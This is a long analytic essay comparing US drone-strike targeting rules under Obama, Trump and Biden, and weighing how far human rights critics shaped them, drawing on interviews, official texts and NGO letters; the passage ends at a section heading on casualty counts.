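The Presidential Policy Guidance (PPG) divided approval into two stages. An agency that wanted to carry out strikes first had to propose an operational plan that stated its aims, its basis in international law, how long the authority would last and which aircraft it might use. Lawyers and senior officials from several departments reviewed the plan, and the president personally decided whether to approve it.

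Once a plan was approved, the agency could nominate people to kill. The White House required a profile of each nominee that recorded gaps and contradictions in the intelligence, and a separate assessment by the National Counterterrorism Center. The deputy heads of State, Defense, Justice and other departments then had to weigh any credible information that cast doubt on the case. The head of the nominating agency could approve the killing after notifying the president, but only if all the other department heads agreed. If any of them disagreed, or if the target was American, the president decided. Officials had to review every approved name once a year.

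Officials could approve the killing of a known person only if that person's activities posed a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons". This test was stricter than the law as the government understood it, which allowed it to kill members of al-Qaeda for their membership alone. *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force*, the White House's three-page fact sheet for the public, states that not all terrorists pose such a threat and that the United States will not use lethal force against those who do not.

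However, a threat is hard to describe as both "continuing" and "imminent". An imminent threat in human rights law is one that is about to be carried out, but a man who has planned attacks and means to plan more can pose a continuing threat for years, even when he is not about to attack. In their December 2013 letter, Human Rights Watch and eight other groups objected that officials had previously defined imminence by the opportunity to attack the target rather than by how soon the target would strike. They thought the word "continuing" had the same effect, and that this reading was inconsistent with international law.

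The PPG also made capture the preferred option. Every proposal to kill had to include an assessment of whether capture was feasible, and if capture became feasible after approval, the case had to go back to the deputies for a quick review. The main stated reason was that prisoners provide intelligence. Officials could not propose a killing as punishment or as a substitute for a trial. The nine groups replied that Obama had not explained how anyone would judge feasibility, and asked the government to show why capture had been impossible in each past case.

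An approved target was still not enough for a strike. The agency also needed:

- near certainty that the target was present;
- near certainty that no non-combatants would be injured or killed;
- an assessment that capture was not feasible at the time of the operation;
- an assessment that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat;
- an assessment that no other reasonable alternative existed.

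Obama said in a speech at the National Defense University on 23 May that the second of these applied before "any strike", and he called it "the highest standard we can set" (White House 2013). The classified text was weaker, because both near certainty requirements applied only "absent extraordinary circumstances". A separate clause let the president approve lawful strikes outside the guidance, for instance against someone who threatened the citizens of another country.

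The secret PPG did not prohibit signature strikes, although the news agency Inter Press Service reported that the public fact sheet appeared to signal their end. The PPG has a section on "terrorist targets other than identified" high-value individuals. Its examples are vehicle bombs and explosives stores, but the category was not limited to objects. Agencies had to use all reasonably available means to identify a target and explain why they needed to strike targets they could not name. These requirements made signature strikes harder to justify.

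None of these rules applied in "areas of active hostilities". Obama's speech exempted the "Afghan war theater" until the end of 2014. American forces would keep striking senior al-Qaeda members there, as well as fighters massing to attack coalition troops. He did not say whether the theatre ended at the Pakistani border. In 2014 the administration began a large air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria and decided that the PPG would not apply there, according to Just Security's *The Biden Drone Playbook*. It later exempted parts of Libya too. A president could therefore suspend the strictest rules by reclassifying a place, and Obama did so where the fighting was heaviest.

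The agency had to send the National Security Staff a preliminary written report within 48 hours of a strike. The report covered why the agency believed the strike had met the criteria, the number of combatants killed or wounded, any collateral damage and the weapons used. "Appropriate Members" of Congress received notice of each new plan and each operation, and an update at least every three months on who was approved for killing. This fell short of the ten groups' request to show the legal opinions to all of Congress and the casualty figures to the public.

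Obama partly met the demand for disclosure, since the speech and the fact sheet gave the main standards immediately. In May 2015, two years after the PPG, the ACLU's *Civil Society Joint Letter to President Obama on Drone Strikes* (2015) still asked for release of the standards, compliance with international law, and oversight by Congress and the courts. The full 18-page text came out only in August 2016, after the ACLU sued. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) points out that even then readers could not learn what kind of intelligence officials needed before deciding to kill someone.

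### The special court and the oversight board

On judicial review, Obama responded to a proposal that the ten groups had rejected. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) on the speech, he asked his administration to consider a special court for lethal strikes or an independent oversight board inside the executive branch. In March, Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's former senior lawyer, had set out the arguments for and against such a court in *A "Drone Court"* (2013).

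Obama thought a court would have the benefit of bringing a third branch of government into the decision, but that it raised "serious constitutional issues about Presidential and judicial authority", which he did not specify. The usual objection is that a judge's role is to decide disputes between parties, and that approving strikes in advance would give judges part of the president's command over the armed forces. A board inside the executive branch would avoid that problem, but Obama feared it would add bureaucracy to national security decisions without increasing public confidence. He promised to explore these and other options with Congress, but none of the later rules created a court or a board.

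The ten groups, including Human Rights Watch, wanted ordinary courts to hear lawsuits after a strike. In their April letter, they asked the government to stop relying so broadly on defences such as the political question doctrine, under which judges leave certain matters to the elected branches, and the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence. Obama's constitutional objection does not apply to this demand, because review after a strike would not have put a judge in the chain of command. The closest he came to addressing it was a remark, in a passage on civil liberties at home, that the state secrets doctrine needed careful constraints.

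The PPG's general provisions state that the guidance creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States or its officials. If an agency ignored the near certainty standard and killed a bystander, the bystander's family could not sue for a breach of the guidance. Executive Order 13732 and Trump's 2017 rules contain almost identical wording.

### The 2016 order on civilian casualties

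The White House's *Executive Order 13732*, which Obama signed on 1 July 2016, comes closest of all the texts to the fourth demand. It covered American operations involving force in armed conflict or self-defence, so unlike the PPG it applied in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. It did not change who approved strikes or who could be targeted.

The order directed agencies to take feasible precautions before an attack, such as warning civilians or changing the timing, and to train personnel in simulations that included civilians. After an attack, agencies were to investigate reported civilian casualties using credible information from all sources, including non-governmental organisations. They were also to acknowledge responsibility and offer condolences, including "ex gratia" payments, which a government makes without admitting that it owes them. The order provided for much of the redress that the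 ten groups had requested, but agencies had to take these steps only "as appropriate" and "consistent with mission objectives", and the order gave families no right to payment.

The order also told agencies to "continue" these measures, which presented them as existing practice, although the nine groups had written in 2013 that Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch found no evidence of any American condolence payment in Pakistan or Yemen. The order applied to "present and future operations", which left out the strikes the critics had spent years documenting. In October 2016, the ACLU's *Coalition letter to President Obama on Implementation of Executive Order* (2016) called the order a positive step and also asked the administration to investigate ten past strikes.

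Another section required the government to publish casualty figures every year. Trump revoked it in 2019 with the *Executive Order on Revocation of Reporting Requirement*, which did not apply to the clauses on precautions, investigations and condolences.

### Trump's 2017 rules

The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), or PSP, replaced the PPG and applied wherever the United States acted abroad. Its general rules no longer distinguished between areas of active hostilities and everywhere else.

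The largest change concerned who could be targeted. Under Obama, each identified target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat. The PSP applied the test to the target's group instead. The United States had to be able to fight the group lawfully, and the group had to be either engaged in "ongoing hostilities" against the United States or a continuing, imminent threat to it. A foot soldier in such a group could therefore be targeted even if he personally threatened no American. The PSP also dropped Obama's separate, more demanding process for unidentified targets. An annex said that agencies need not distinguish between identified high-value targets and others when they proposed operations.

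The PSP also moved decisions down from the White House. Agencies proposed "operating principles", which could cover a single strike or "a persistent campaign". The unredacted text required the president's approval when a group was new to the list. Officials blacked out most of the other conditions requiring his approval. Otherwise, the deputy heads of departments could agree to a proposal among themselves. Each proposal specified how far the power to approve individual operations would be delegated, so a commander could order many strikes under one approval.

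Reporting also slowed, because agencies had 14 days from the end of an operation or campaign instead of 48 hours from each strike. In a long campaign, the first written report required by the rules might come months after a civilian's death. The PSP did call for independent analysis after operations, partly so that the government could give "a factual response" to claims of civilian casualties.

Some of Obama's standards survived. Capture was now only "generally preferred", depending on a risk analysis, but agencies still could not kill if a reasonable alternative existed, and they still needed near certainty that they would not harm non-combatants. *The Biden Drone Playbook* gives some credit to the career officials who drafted the PSP, and judges the result far better than one might have expected from a president who had promised to commit war crimes.

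The surviving wording did not always apply in practice. The ACLU's analysis of the PSP cites *New York Times* reporting that Trump officials used exceptions in some countries to require only "reasonable certainty" that civilian men would not be harmed, while keeping the standard of near certainty for women and children. The *Times* had also reported that the PSP itself lowered the required certainty that the target was present from "near" to "reasonable." That is probably right, but officials blacked out the relevant words.

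The ACLU's broader reading of the PSP is sometimes too harsh. It argues that the rules allowed force against a mere "threat", quoting a principle that a killing must be reasonably necessary to address the threat posed by a group. But the rules also required ongoing hostilities or an imminent threat. The stronger criticism is that the targeted individual did not have to pose an imminent threat. Thirteen organisations, working from press reports, had already made this criticism in 2018 in Amnesty International USA's *NGO Statement on Reported Changes to U.S. Policy*. They argued that dropping the requirement that the individual pose an imminent threat amounted to authorising unlawful killing outside armed conflict.

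In the same 2018 statement, critics called near certainty "an important safeguard" and asked Trump to keep it. In 2013 they had doubted the government's promise to meet that standard because of its record.

### Biden's 2022 memorandum

Biden suspended the PSP on his first day in office, and in October 2022 he signed its replacement, the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. According to Kokotakis's *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums* (2023), it applied in every country except Iraq and Syria.

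The memorandum returned to Obama's rules on the main standards. It again required that each targeted individual pose a continuing, imminent threat and that capture be infeasible, and it kept the requirement of near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed. The annex lists "near certainty" among its defined terms, but the definition is withheld from the released copy.

Biden's rules for approving strikes were stricter than Obama's. The president had to approve every named target, whereas the PPG let an agency head do so if the departments were unanimous. The president now also had to grant a special exception, called a "variance", for any strike on someone other than an approved, named person, any strike that could not meet the targeting criteria, and any attempt to target an American. For each variance, the agency had to explain why force was lawful and necessary. However, the president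 could write variances into the plan for a country in advance, so an exception could become a standing permission.

As under Obama, these rules did not cover strikes in self-defence, including the defence of foreign partners. A strike to defend allied Somali troops, for example, would not need a named target approved by the president.

Agencies again had 48 hours to submit a preliminary report, and now had seven days to submit a formal one. Both were to include the number and identities of the people killed and any potential civilian casualties. The leaders of both houses of Congress and the senior members of the relevant committees received notice of operations and the results of the annual review of targets. The reports on individual strikes stayed inside the government, and the memorandum set up no system of payments or apologies.

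Biden did worse than Obama on disclosure. *The Biden Drone Playbook* notes that he gave no speech about the new rules and did not even issue a fact sheet. The public learned of the memorandum from a newspaper. The ACLU points out that the redacted texts of the Obama, Trump and Biden rules became public only after it and the *New York Times* sued.

### The return of the 2017 rules

*The Biden Drone Playbook* also warned in 2022 that the next administration could roll back the new standards. On 30 January 2025, ten days into his second term, Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and reinstated the PSP, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The test for targets again applied to the group, and the president no longer had to approve each name.

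Hegseth's directive followed in February, when he met the leaders of US Africa Command in Germany. Officials told CBS News that it gave commanders more freedom to choose targets, and that those at the meeting had discussed al-Shabaab in Somalia and the Houthis in Yemen. A senior defence official said that faster decisions and a lower threshold might weaken armed groups sooner, but acknowledged that they also raised the risk of mistakes and civilian deaths. In the same month the administration dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Hegseth explained that he wanted no "roadblocks" to the president's orders. The PSP still requires legal review, but that review restrains commanders only if the lawyers feel free to object.

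The February 2026 White House report names the PSP as the framework in force since its reinstatement. The report covers changes made during 2025, so it would not record a rule adopted later. Other evidence from 2026 suggests less interest in preventing civilian harm. In September, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that the United States had sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a group it had co-founded. Executive Order 13732 had directed agencies to share best practices for protecting civilians with foreign partners.

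### Comparing the texts with the demands

The ratings in the table are based on what each text provided, not how officials applied it. "Partly" means the text granted some of what the ten groups requested. The third demand has two columns because the results for Congress and the courts differed so much.

| Rules | 1. Disclosure | 2. International law | 3a. Congress | 3b. Courts | 4. Civilian harm |
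|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPG, 2013 | Partly met: fact sheet at once, redacted text in 2016 | Partly met: individual threat (3.A) and near certainty (1.C.8), but no presumption of civilian status | Partly met: notice to "appropriate Members" (section 7) | Not met: no enforceable rights (8.A) | Partly met: internal 48-hour report (section 6) |
| Executive Order 13732, 2016 | Partly met: public at once, with yearly figures (section 3), but no targeting criteria | Not met: no new legal obligations (5(d)) | Not met: no clause on oversight | Not met: no enforceable rights (5(e)) | Partly met: investigations and condolences "as appropriate" (2(b)) |
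| PSP, 2017 | Not met: no clause on publication, redacted text in 2021 | Not met: threat test applies to groups (2.A) | Partly met: each proposal provides for notice (Annex A, item 10) | Not met: no enforceable rights (6.A) | Partly met: internal analysis and report (2.D, section 5) |
| Biden memorandum, 2022 | Not met: no clause on publication, redacted text in 2023 | Partly met: individual threat restored (3.B) | Partly met: notice to leaders and committees (section 9) | Not met: review by government lawyers only (section 5) | Partly met: internal reports at 48 hours and seven days (section 8) |
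| PSP, reinstated 2025 | Partly met: redacted text already public, but not Hegseth's directive | Not met: as in 2017 (2.A) | Partly met: as in 2017 (Annex A, item 10) | Not met: as in 2017 (6.A) | Partly met: as in 2017 (2.D, section 5) |

No text fully met any demand. Two of the marks are debatable. The 2016 order did not specify which "signatures" justified a strike or how officials decided who counted as a militant, both of which the groups had asked for. A more generous reader could still call the fourth demand met, since the order provided for investigation, acknowledgement, payment and public figures. The demand on international law was mainly about whom the government could kill outside a war, and the PSP dropped the individual test for such killings. One could still mark the PSP "partly" on this demand, because it kept the requirement of near certainty that non-combatants would not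 be harmed and allowed killing only if no reasonable alternative existed.

The executive branch moved closer to the critics' demands mostly by adding procedure. It wrote down its standards, involved more departments, set deadlines for reports and notified selected members of Congress. These changes left the final decision with the president and his subordinates. No president offered judicial review, which would have given outsiders the power to find a strike unlawful.

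The rules on who could be targeted and who had to approve strikes were also the easiest to reverse, and each reversal came without a vote in Congress. The requirement to disclose such changes is harder to reverse because it is set by statute, which a president cannot repeal by memorandum. The White House reported the 2025 change under that statute, which requires it to report changes to the rules on military force every year.

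### Why matching words do not prove influence

The PPG contains much of the critics' vocabulary, such as imminent threat, a preference for capture, and last resort. Both sides could have taken these terms from human rights law and the law of self-defence, where they are standard. Government lawyers knew that law before any human rights group wrote to them.

The critics sometimes took their words from the government. The ten groups' letter quotes John Brennan on publishing civilian deaths. It supports a presumption that unidentified people are civilians by citing a 2012 Army manual that already required soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. If a later rule had adopted that presumption, the presumption would have been as likely to come from Army lawyers as from the letter.

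An administration can also adopt its critics' language while moving away from their demands. In its civilian casualty report of August 2026, the Pentagon acknowledged a "moral imperative" to mitigate and respond to civilian harm, as Human Rights Watch notes. By then, the looser targeting rules had been back in force for eighteen months. Someone who looked only for matching phrases would still count the report as a success for the ethicists.

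A clause that only the critics had reason to want, or a phrase found only in their work, would be better textual evidence. Dated drafts would be better still. A 2011 draft containing the near certainty standard would show that the letters of 2013 did not prompt it. The case for influence would be strong if the standard first appeared a week after officials circulated a critical report, in a draft with a margin note naming that report. The government has released only final texts, but a few passages in them look like responses to outsiders.

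A footnote in the 2013 fact sheet defines non-combatants in almost the same words as the PPG, then adds a sentence denying that the government treats all military-aged men near a target as combatants. The denial appears to respond to criticism, since the ten groups had just complained that officials might be using too broad a definition of "combatant". But the definition in the PPG, which officials had to follow, does not include that sentence. On this point, the critics seem to have affected how the administration presented its rule in public, but not the rule itself.

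Executive Order 13732 provides stronger evidence of outside influence. It directed agencies to consider information from non-governmental organisations when they investigated civilian deaths, and to explain, where feasible, why official figures differed from credible outside ones. These clauses make sense only because outside groups had been investigating strikes and counting the dead. They are evidence that the people who wrote the order knew of this work, but not that they knew of the philosophical arguments.

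Obama's speech contains the nearest thing to a philosophical argument. He warned that the precision and secrecy of drone strikes can shield a government from the scrutiny that sending troops invites, and can lead a president to see the strikes as "a cure-all for terrorism". He gave this as his reason for insisting on strong oversight. The warning is close to the moral hazard argument Kreps and Kaag had made ten months earlier, but Obama named no author, and he could have reached the same conclusion on his own after four years of approving strikes.

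The final texts are not enough to determine which of these explanations is right. Heupel and colleagues also interviewed people involved. They attributed the safeguards to pressure and strategic arguments, and found little sign that moral conviction had produced them.

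## What officials say moved them

Heupel, Heaphy and Heaphy (2022) used documents and the recollections of participants and close observers to reconstruct how the Obama administration came to write its drone rules. Drones are one of five cases in their book, *US Counterterrorism and the Human Rights of Foreigners Abroad*, alongside torture, detention at Guantánamo, refugee resettlement and foreign surveillance. For each case, they decided in advance what coercion, strategic learning and moral persuasion would look like, then compared these descriptions with the evidence.

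They conducted 57 interviews for the whole book between 2017 and 2019. The notes to the drone chapter name six interviewees, and only two of them were former officials. Luke Hartig had been senior director for counterterrorism at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy, and Larry Lewis had advised the State Department's human rights bureau. The other four were Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, and three people from human rights groups.

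Heupel and colleagues concluded that both the Presidential Policy Guidance of 2013 and Executive Order 13732 of 2016 resulted from strategic learning, meaning that officials adopted the rules because they expected them to serve American interests. Their book covers only cases in which a safeguard followed, so it can show how arguments for safeguards succeed but not how often they fail.

### Pressure that failed before 2013

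Campaigners first tried to force change through the courts, but no lawsuit against the strikes themselves succeeded. In 2011 a federal judge also rejected an ACLU suit for records under the Freedom of Information Act, although an appeals court revived it in March 2013, two months before the Presidential Policy Guidance (PPG).

Publicity had little more effect. Researchers and human rights groups published body counts, photographs and interviews with victims' families, but most Americans kept supporting the strikes. The UN held its first formal discussions of the subject only in late 2013, after Obama had announced his rules.

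Pakistan had more leverage in principle, since the strikes took place on its territory. Its government condemned them, and one of its high courts ruled that they violated the country's sovereignty. But Heupel and colleagues found Pakistan's demands too vague and inconsistent to be effective. The United States reduced the strikes for a while and then resumed them. Heupel and colleagues also write that the White House punished Pakistan with sanctions for its opposition, but the headline of the newspaper article they cite refers to a Senate panel cutting aid.

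The lawsuits failed mainly over the rules on killing. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that in 2014, after the ACLU and the *New York Times* had sued, the administration released its legal memorandum on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen.

### Three arguments from American interests

According to Heupel and colleagues, three arguments reached senior officials from 2009 onwards.

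The first was about presidential power. In 2001 Congress authorised the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the September 11 attacks and those who harboured them. A president who could connect a strike to that authorisation needed no further vote from Congress, and judges were unlikely to intervene if he also invoked self-defence. Without written rules, one person could decide whom to kill abroad. Some White House staff reportedly feared that this would upset the balance between the branches of government and eventually destabilise the country's politics.

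The second argument, about precedent, came mainly from the president's advisers at the NSC. Few countries had armed drones when the American campaigns began, but many more were going to acquire them. If the United States kept its targeting decisions secret and unexplained, it could hardly object when others did the same. American standards could also serve as the starting point for international negotiations, which would give Washington more influence over the result.

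The third argument came from the intelligence agencies, which worried that killing suspects lost them information that prisoners might reveal, such as a planned attack or the location of a more senior commander.

The evidence for these arguments is weaker than the confident summary suggests. The chapter's notes cite Anderson, who was not an official, for the first and third arguments, and Lewis for the second. But Lewis was probably not present when officials debated the PPG. The Intercept's *Obama Worries Future Presidents Will Wage Perpetual, Covert Drone War* links his 2013 research on drone strikes to the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the military, and the book's bibliography lists a study he co-wrote for the center in 2014. He may have learned of the earlier debate from colleagues.

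Officials also considered the drawbacks of having rules. Militants might learn from published procedures how to avoid strikes. More reviews would take time and money and limit the president's freedom. Some officials feared that critics would next demand equally high standards for other weapons. But supporters of the rules expected them to settle most of the legal disputes, ease Pakistan's resentment and make future campaigns by human rights groups less damaging. Hartig told Heupel and colleagues that the strategic considerations, taken together, favoured having rules.

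If these arguments produced the PPG, they should explain what it contains. The intelligence argument explains the preference for capture, since the PPG itself gives intelligence as the reason. The worry about presidential power only partly fits the many layers of review, because the president kept the final decision and no outsider could overrule him. Neither argument explains why officials required near certainty that no civilian would die. The precedent argument could explain it, if officials wanted other countries to be equally careful. But the PPG was a poor model for other governments because it was secret until August 2016, and before then they could read only Obama's speech and a three-page summary.

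Of the benefits officials expected, calmer relations with Pakistan and fewer damaging campaigns best match the civilian standard. Officials could expect these benefits only because Pakistanis and human rights groups were already objecting to the deaths. Heupel and colleagues count this as strategic learning because nobody was forcing the administration to act at that moment, but that label understates the critics' role.

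### The evidence on moral argument

Heupel and colleagues acknowledge that some officials had moral concerns, but find little sign that these were decisive. Hartig told them that the White House generally regarded the killings as necessary and useful, provided that they became more accurate. In the speech announcing the PPG, Obama argued that neither conventional war nor waiting for attacks offered a "moral safe harbor". He also expressed regret while defending the policy, saying that the civilian deaths "will haunt us as long as we live" (PBS, *Obama Defends Drone Strikes But Says No Cure All*).

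The book also cites John Brennan, "then CIA Director", as suggesting in 2011 that the strikes might be morally difficult but were necessary, and that further debate about their morality was pointless. But Brennan was Obama's counterterrorism adviser at the White House until 2013, and the book's bibliography dates the Senate hearing on his CIA nomination to February of that year. The speech the book cites is from 2012. The wrong job title makes Brennan seem more distant from the PPG than he was, since he worked at the White House, where officials were writing it.

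Brennan's speech, "The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy", also gives little support to the claim that he dismissed ethics. In it he argued that the strikes were ethical as well as legal and wise. He evidently thought the administration had to answer the moral criticism, but nothing in the speech suggests that the criticism persuaded him.

### From public shaming to private meetings

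Some human rights groups changed their approach once they saw that shaming was not working. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Human Rights First met White House staff and gave them research on the long-term strategic harm from the strikes. Hartig told Heupel and colleagues that such groups took part in confidential sessions where officials debated drafts of the policy.

This is the most direct evidence that critics had access to the people writing the rules, but it is hard to tell how much of the rules they saw. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty signed the joint letter of April 2013, which asked Obama to disclose his targeting standards. In Common Dreams' *Groups Urge Obama to Finally Come Clean on Drone Strikes* (2013), a White House spokeswoman replied that the administration would disclose as much as it could about its standards and process, as soon as it could. If the groups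 had already read full drafts, they were publicly asking for something they had seen, perhaps without saying so because the sessions were confidential. Officials may instead have discussed only selected parts with them, or the sessions may have taken place after the letter.

Other critics had less rewarding meetings. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former NSC and Pentagon official, interviewed people who had advised senior policymakers. In *Weird Birds* (2018), she reports that critics described officials who were purely in "receive mode", listening to concerns but not discussing them. She thought this happened even when the administration might have had a good answer.

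The groups continued to seek publicity after they began meeting officials. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty released their big field investigations five months after the PPG. Publicity and meetings probably reinforced each other, because officials had more reason to consult an organisation whose next report might embarrass them.

Private consultation also changed what the groups said, because it gave them a reason to put moral objections in strategic terms. This makes it harder to tell afterwards whether officials learned a strategic lesson or were persuaded by a moral argument.

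### How the 2016 order came about

Disagreement inside the government continued after the PPG. The guidance required near certainty that civilians would be safe, but gave agencies little direction on how to achieve this through better training or intelligence. Reformers first took their case to the Pentagon, which resisted stricter rules, and then to the president's advisers and other departments.

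State Department advisers made two main arguments, according to Heupel and colleagues. The first was that careless strikes could create more enemies than they killed, because armed groups used civilian deaths in their propaganda and recruited from victims' families. The advisers also presented data suggesting that better protection of civilians made operations more effective. Their second argument was that the United States could lose legitimacy, and with it the support of allies and of people in the countries where it fought, because the Pentagon rarely accepted responsibility for civilian deaths.

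The military replied that the existing rules were good enough and only needed better implementation. The CIA feared that detailed public reports would expose secret operations. The order's drafters accommodated both. To avoid offending the military, they presented the order as a collection of the military's own best practices with a few additions, which helps explain why it told agencies to "continue" measures that critics said they had seldom seen. The order also let agencies withhold details from the public casualty figures.

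By this time, according to Sarah Holewinski, a board member of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, many former staff of human rights groups were working in the administration. These officials knew how to investigate and reduce civilian harm, and were more open to further reform. Their influence is easy to miss because someone who leaves a campaign group to join the government then counts as an insider. Similarly, Lewis had studied civilian casualties as a researcher before he advised the State Department. Heupel and colleagues credit the department with bringing data to the debate, but part of that expertise had come from outside.

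In April 2015 Obama announced that a drone strike in Pakistan had killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. He apologised and promised their families compensation. Heupel and colleagues judged that the deaths never caused a scandal large enough to force a new policy. They may still have contributed to the order, because it asked agencies to consider doing for other victims what Obama had done for these two families. According to The Intercept's *Testing Obama's Transparency Pledge, Groups Send List of Drone Strikes to Investigate*, Weinstein and Lo Porto were still the only civilian victims the White House had acknowledged by name in seven years.

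The evidence for strategic learning is better for the order than for the PPG. Lewis had worked in the State Department, where some of the main arguments originated, and the order's opening paragraph repeats those arguments almost point by point. It states that protecting civilians helps the United States keep the support of partner governments and makes its operations more legitimate. However, Lewis was describing the success of his own side's arguments.

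### Obama's account of his critics

In August 2016, almost eight weeks after signing the order, Obama gave his fullest public answer to the question of who had influenced him. He told Jonathan Chait of *New York* magazine that many of the internal reforms "had less to do with" what the left, Human Rights Watch or Amnesty were saying (Chait 2016, *Barack Obama on 5 Days That Shaped His Presidency*). He said he was troubled by the rising number of strikes and by how routine they had become for the military and the CIA. He feared that a future president could fight secret wars all over the world without any democratic debate.

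He then said that because the same organisations continued "to question and protest", "we kept on going" and the reforms got "pushed all the way through". He also thought criticism had stopped the government from becoming too comfortable with "a pretty antiseptic way of disposing of enemies".

Earlier in the interview, in a less noticed passage, Obama gave outsiders more credit. He said that "legitimate concerns that people had" about presidential and military power led to the policy he announced in 2013. He did not say who these people were, and they could have been campaigners, members of Congress or his own staff. But his remark does not fit easily with the claim that the reforms began mainly with his own unease.

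Obama's fear of an unaccountable president matches the first of the three arguments in Heupel and colleagues, and is better evidence for it than Anderson's interview because Obama made the decision. His worry about antiseptic killing resembles Kreps and Kaag's moral hazard argument and suggests that his motive was partly moral. Heupel and colleagues looked for moral persuasion among a "sufficient number" of policymakers, but the PPG needed only the president's signature. Obama's conscience could therefore have mattered a great deal even if most of his advisers thought in terms of costs and benefits.

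His account does not explain why the PPG came in 2013, three years after strikes in Pakistan peaked. In April 2016, Obama told students at the University of Chicago that in his first years in office the legal and administrative structure for drones was "underdeveloped relative to how fast the technology was moving", and that "the potential for abuse" had made a structure necessary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Obama's Latest Admission on Drone Strikes* replied that he had therefore authorised strikes for more than four years under a system he considered inadequate.

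The 2012 election is one likely reason officials acted when they did. Jurecic (2016), in *Obama's Term-End Thoughts on Targeted Killing*, recalls a *New York Times* report that the administration had worked on tighter rules in the weeks before the vote, out of concern that Mitt Romney might win and take over the drones. This account fits the argument about presidential power, and it dates some of the work to before Zenko's report and the joint letter of 2013. It also makes the motive look less noble, because Obama's staff apparently saw more need for written limits when someone else might be using the power.

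### Why officials treated drones as special

Schulman noticed that White House officials routinely discussed where to send particular drones, which they don't usually do with fighter jets. To find out why, she interviewed advisers who had sat behind senior officials in National Security Council meetings, mostly under Obama. The interviews were anonymous, and she warned against generalising from them.

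When she asked what they valued in these discussions, nearly all her interviewees first mentioned the attention to civilian risk or the precision of the strikes. One said of decisions under the PPG, "It was a very moral conversation." Interviewees said officials discussed force in active war zones more abstractly. This is compatible with Heupel and colleagues' finding that there was little moral argument behind the creation of the rules. Officials may have written the PPG for strategic reasons and then found that it made them ask whether each death was justified.

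Schulman also remembered a fierce argument in one meeting over whether drones deserved special rules because of how the public saw them rather than what they could do. Critics had helped create that public image. One interviewee thought policymakers gave the views of advocacy groups too much weight as a guide to public opinion, but added that this was "not necessarily a bad thing". If so, the campaigns could affect officials without changing many voters' minds. A former defence official described some of the groups as "reasonable grown-ups trying to help us figure it out".

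Several comments support the claim that drones make force too easy. Interviewees said officials valued drones because they were inexpensive and posed little risk, either politically or to American lives, and one said that some missions would not have happened without them. Participants in the meetings spent much less time discussing whether the strikes were achieving anything, or whether to do nothing instead. They reviewed each target strictly but seem to have given little attention to the larger question many of the philosophers were asking.

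### Reasons to doubt the witnesses

A president looks thoughtful and independent if he says he reformed a policy because it troubled him, but he may look weak on national security if he says activists made him do it. Obama also told Chait that he cared a lot about leaving a legacy of greater openness about strikes. Jurecic thought the interview fitted Obama's long habit of presenting the drone programme as a test of his private conscience.

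Obama was also largely responsible for the rising numbers that alarmed him. The Intercept points out that he ordered nearly nine times as many strikes as Bush. His press secretary, Josh Earnest, later explained that Obama had been describing the situation he inherited. Naureen Shah of Amnesty objected that Obama had ignored his own administration's part in making secret killing normal.

Human rights groups mostly declined to claim success in public, even though donors like to hear that a campaign worked. The ACLU wrote in *President Obama's New, Long-Promised Drone 'Transparency' Is Not Nearly Enough* that the 2016 order and the casualty figures released with it "fall far short" of what was needed. But a group that is still campaigning has reason to say this, because admitting success would take pressure off the government. Campaigners also often told Heupel and colleagues that Obama's wish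 for a legacy had been decisive. That testimony deserves more weight, because they gained nothing by crediting him.

Schulman had worked for the administration she was studying, and most of her interviewees had helped run the process they praised. The Open Society Foundations, which supported her paper, had publicised a letter from human rights groups urging Obama to investigate reported civilian deaths (*Rights Groups Urge President Obama to Address Concerns, New Questions on Drone*). These ties could bias the paper in opposite directions, and it contains both praise for the process and doubts about the strategy.

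The interviews also relied on memory, since Heupel and colleagues spoke to Hartig and Lewis in 2019, six years after the PPG. People often remember an argument but forget where they first heard it. In January 2013, Common Dreams' *Drones Provoke Growing Controversy US* described Zenko's report as "shaping much of the current debate". An NSC adviser could have read the report that week, repeated one of its points in a meeting and later recalled the point as the staff's own. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which arguments officials found convincing than of who thought of them.

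### Who made the precedent argument first

The precedent argument is the best test of this because both officials and critics used it. Critics were the first to make it publicly. Alston warned in 2010 that other states could claim the same broad right to kill that the United States was claiming. Brennan said in his 2012 speech that American drone strikes were setting precedents that other nations might follow, including some that did not share American values. Zenko made the argument at greater length in January 2013.

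Brennan gave his speech two years after Alston's warning, so officials could have picked up the idea from Alston. His report was prominent, and government lawyers had good reason to read it. But officials who had worked on arms control would have known the reasoning already, since the United States has long worried about what its weapons policies encourage others to do. Heupel and colleagues do not say when the argument first came up inside the NSC. A dated memorandum that cited Alston would be strong evidence that the idea came from him, but no such document is public.

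It is also unclear how much the argument mattered to the most senior officials. Lewis described it as central, but Schulman was less sure that they had consciously considered how future adversaries would use the same technology. One of her interviewees, however, called the long debates over strikes an important part of setting norms. The administration also acted on the idea outside the PPG. In February 2015 it required countries that bought American military drones to agree to principles for their proper use, and in October 2016 it led a joint declaration on armed drones that more than 40 countries signed.

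## Strike and casualty counts before and after the rules changed

If the near certainty standard affected how strikes were carried out, fewer civilians should have died once commanders had to meet it. This is hard to check because the US government published no death toll for strikes outside war zones for most of the period, so researchers have had to rely on private organisations that built their totals from news reports.

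### Three ways of counting the dead

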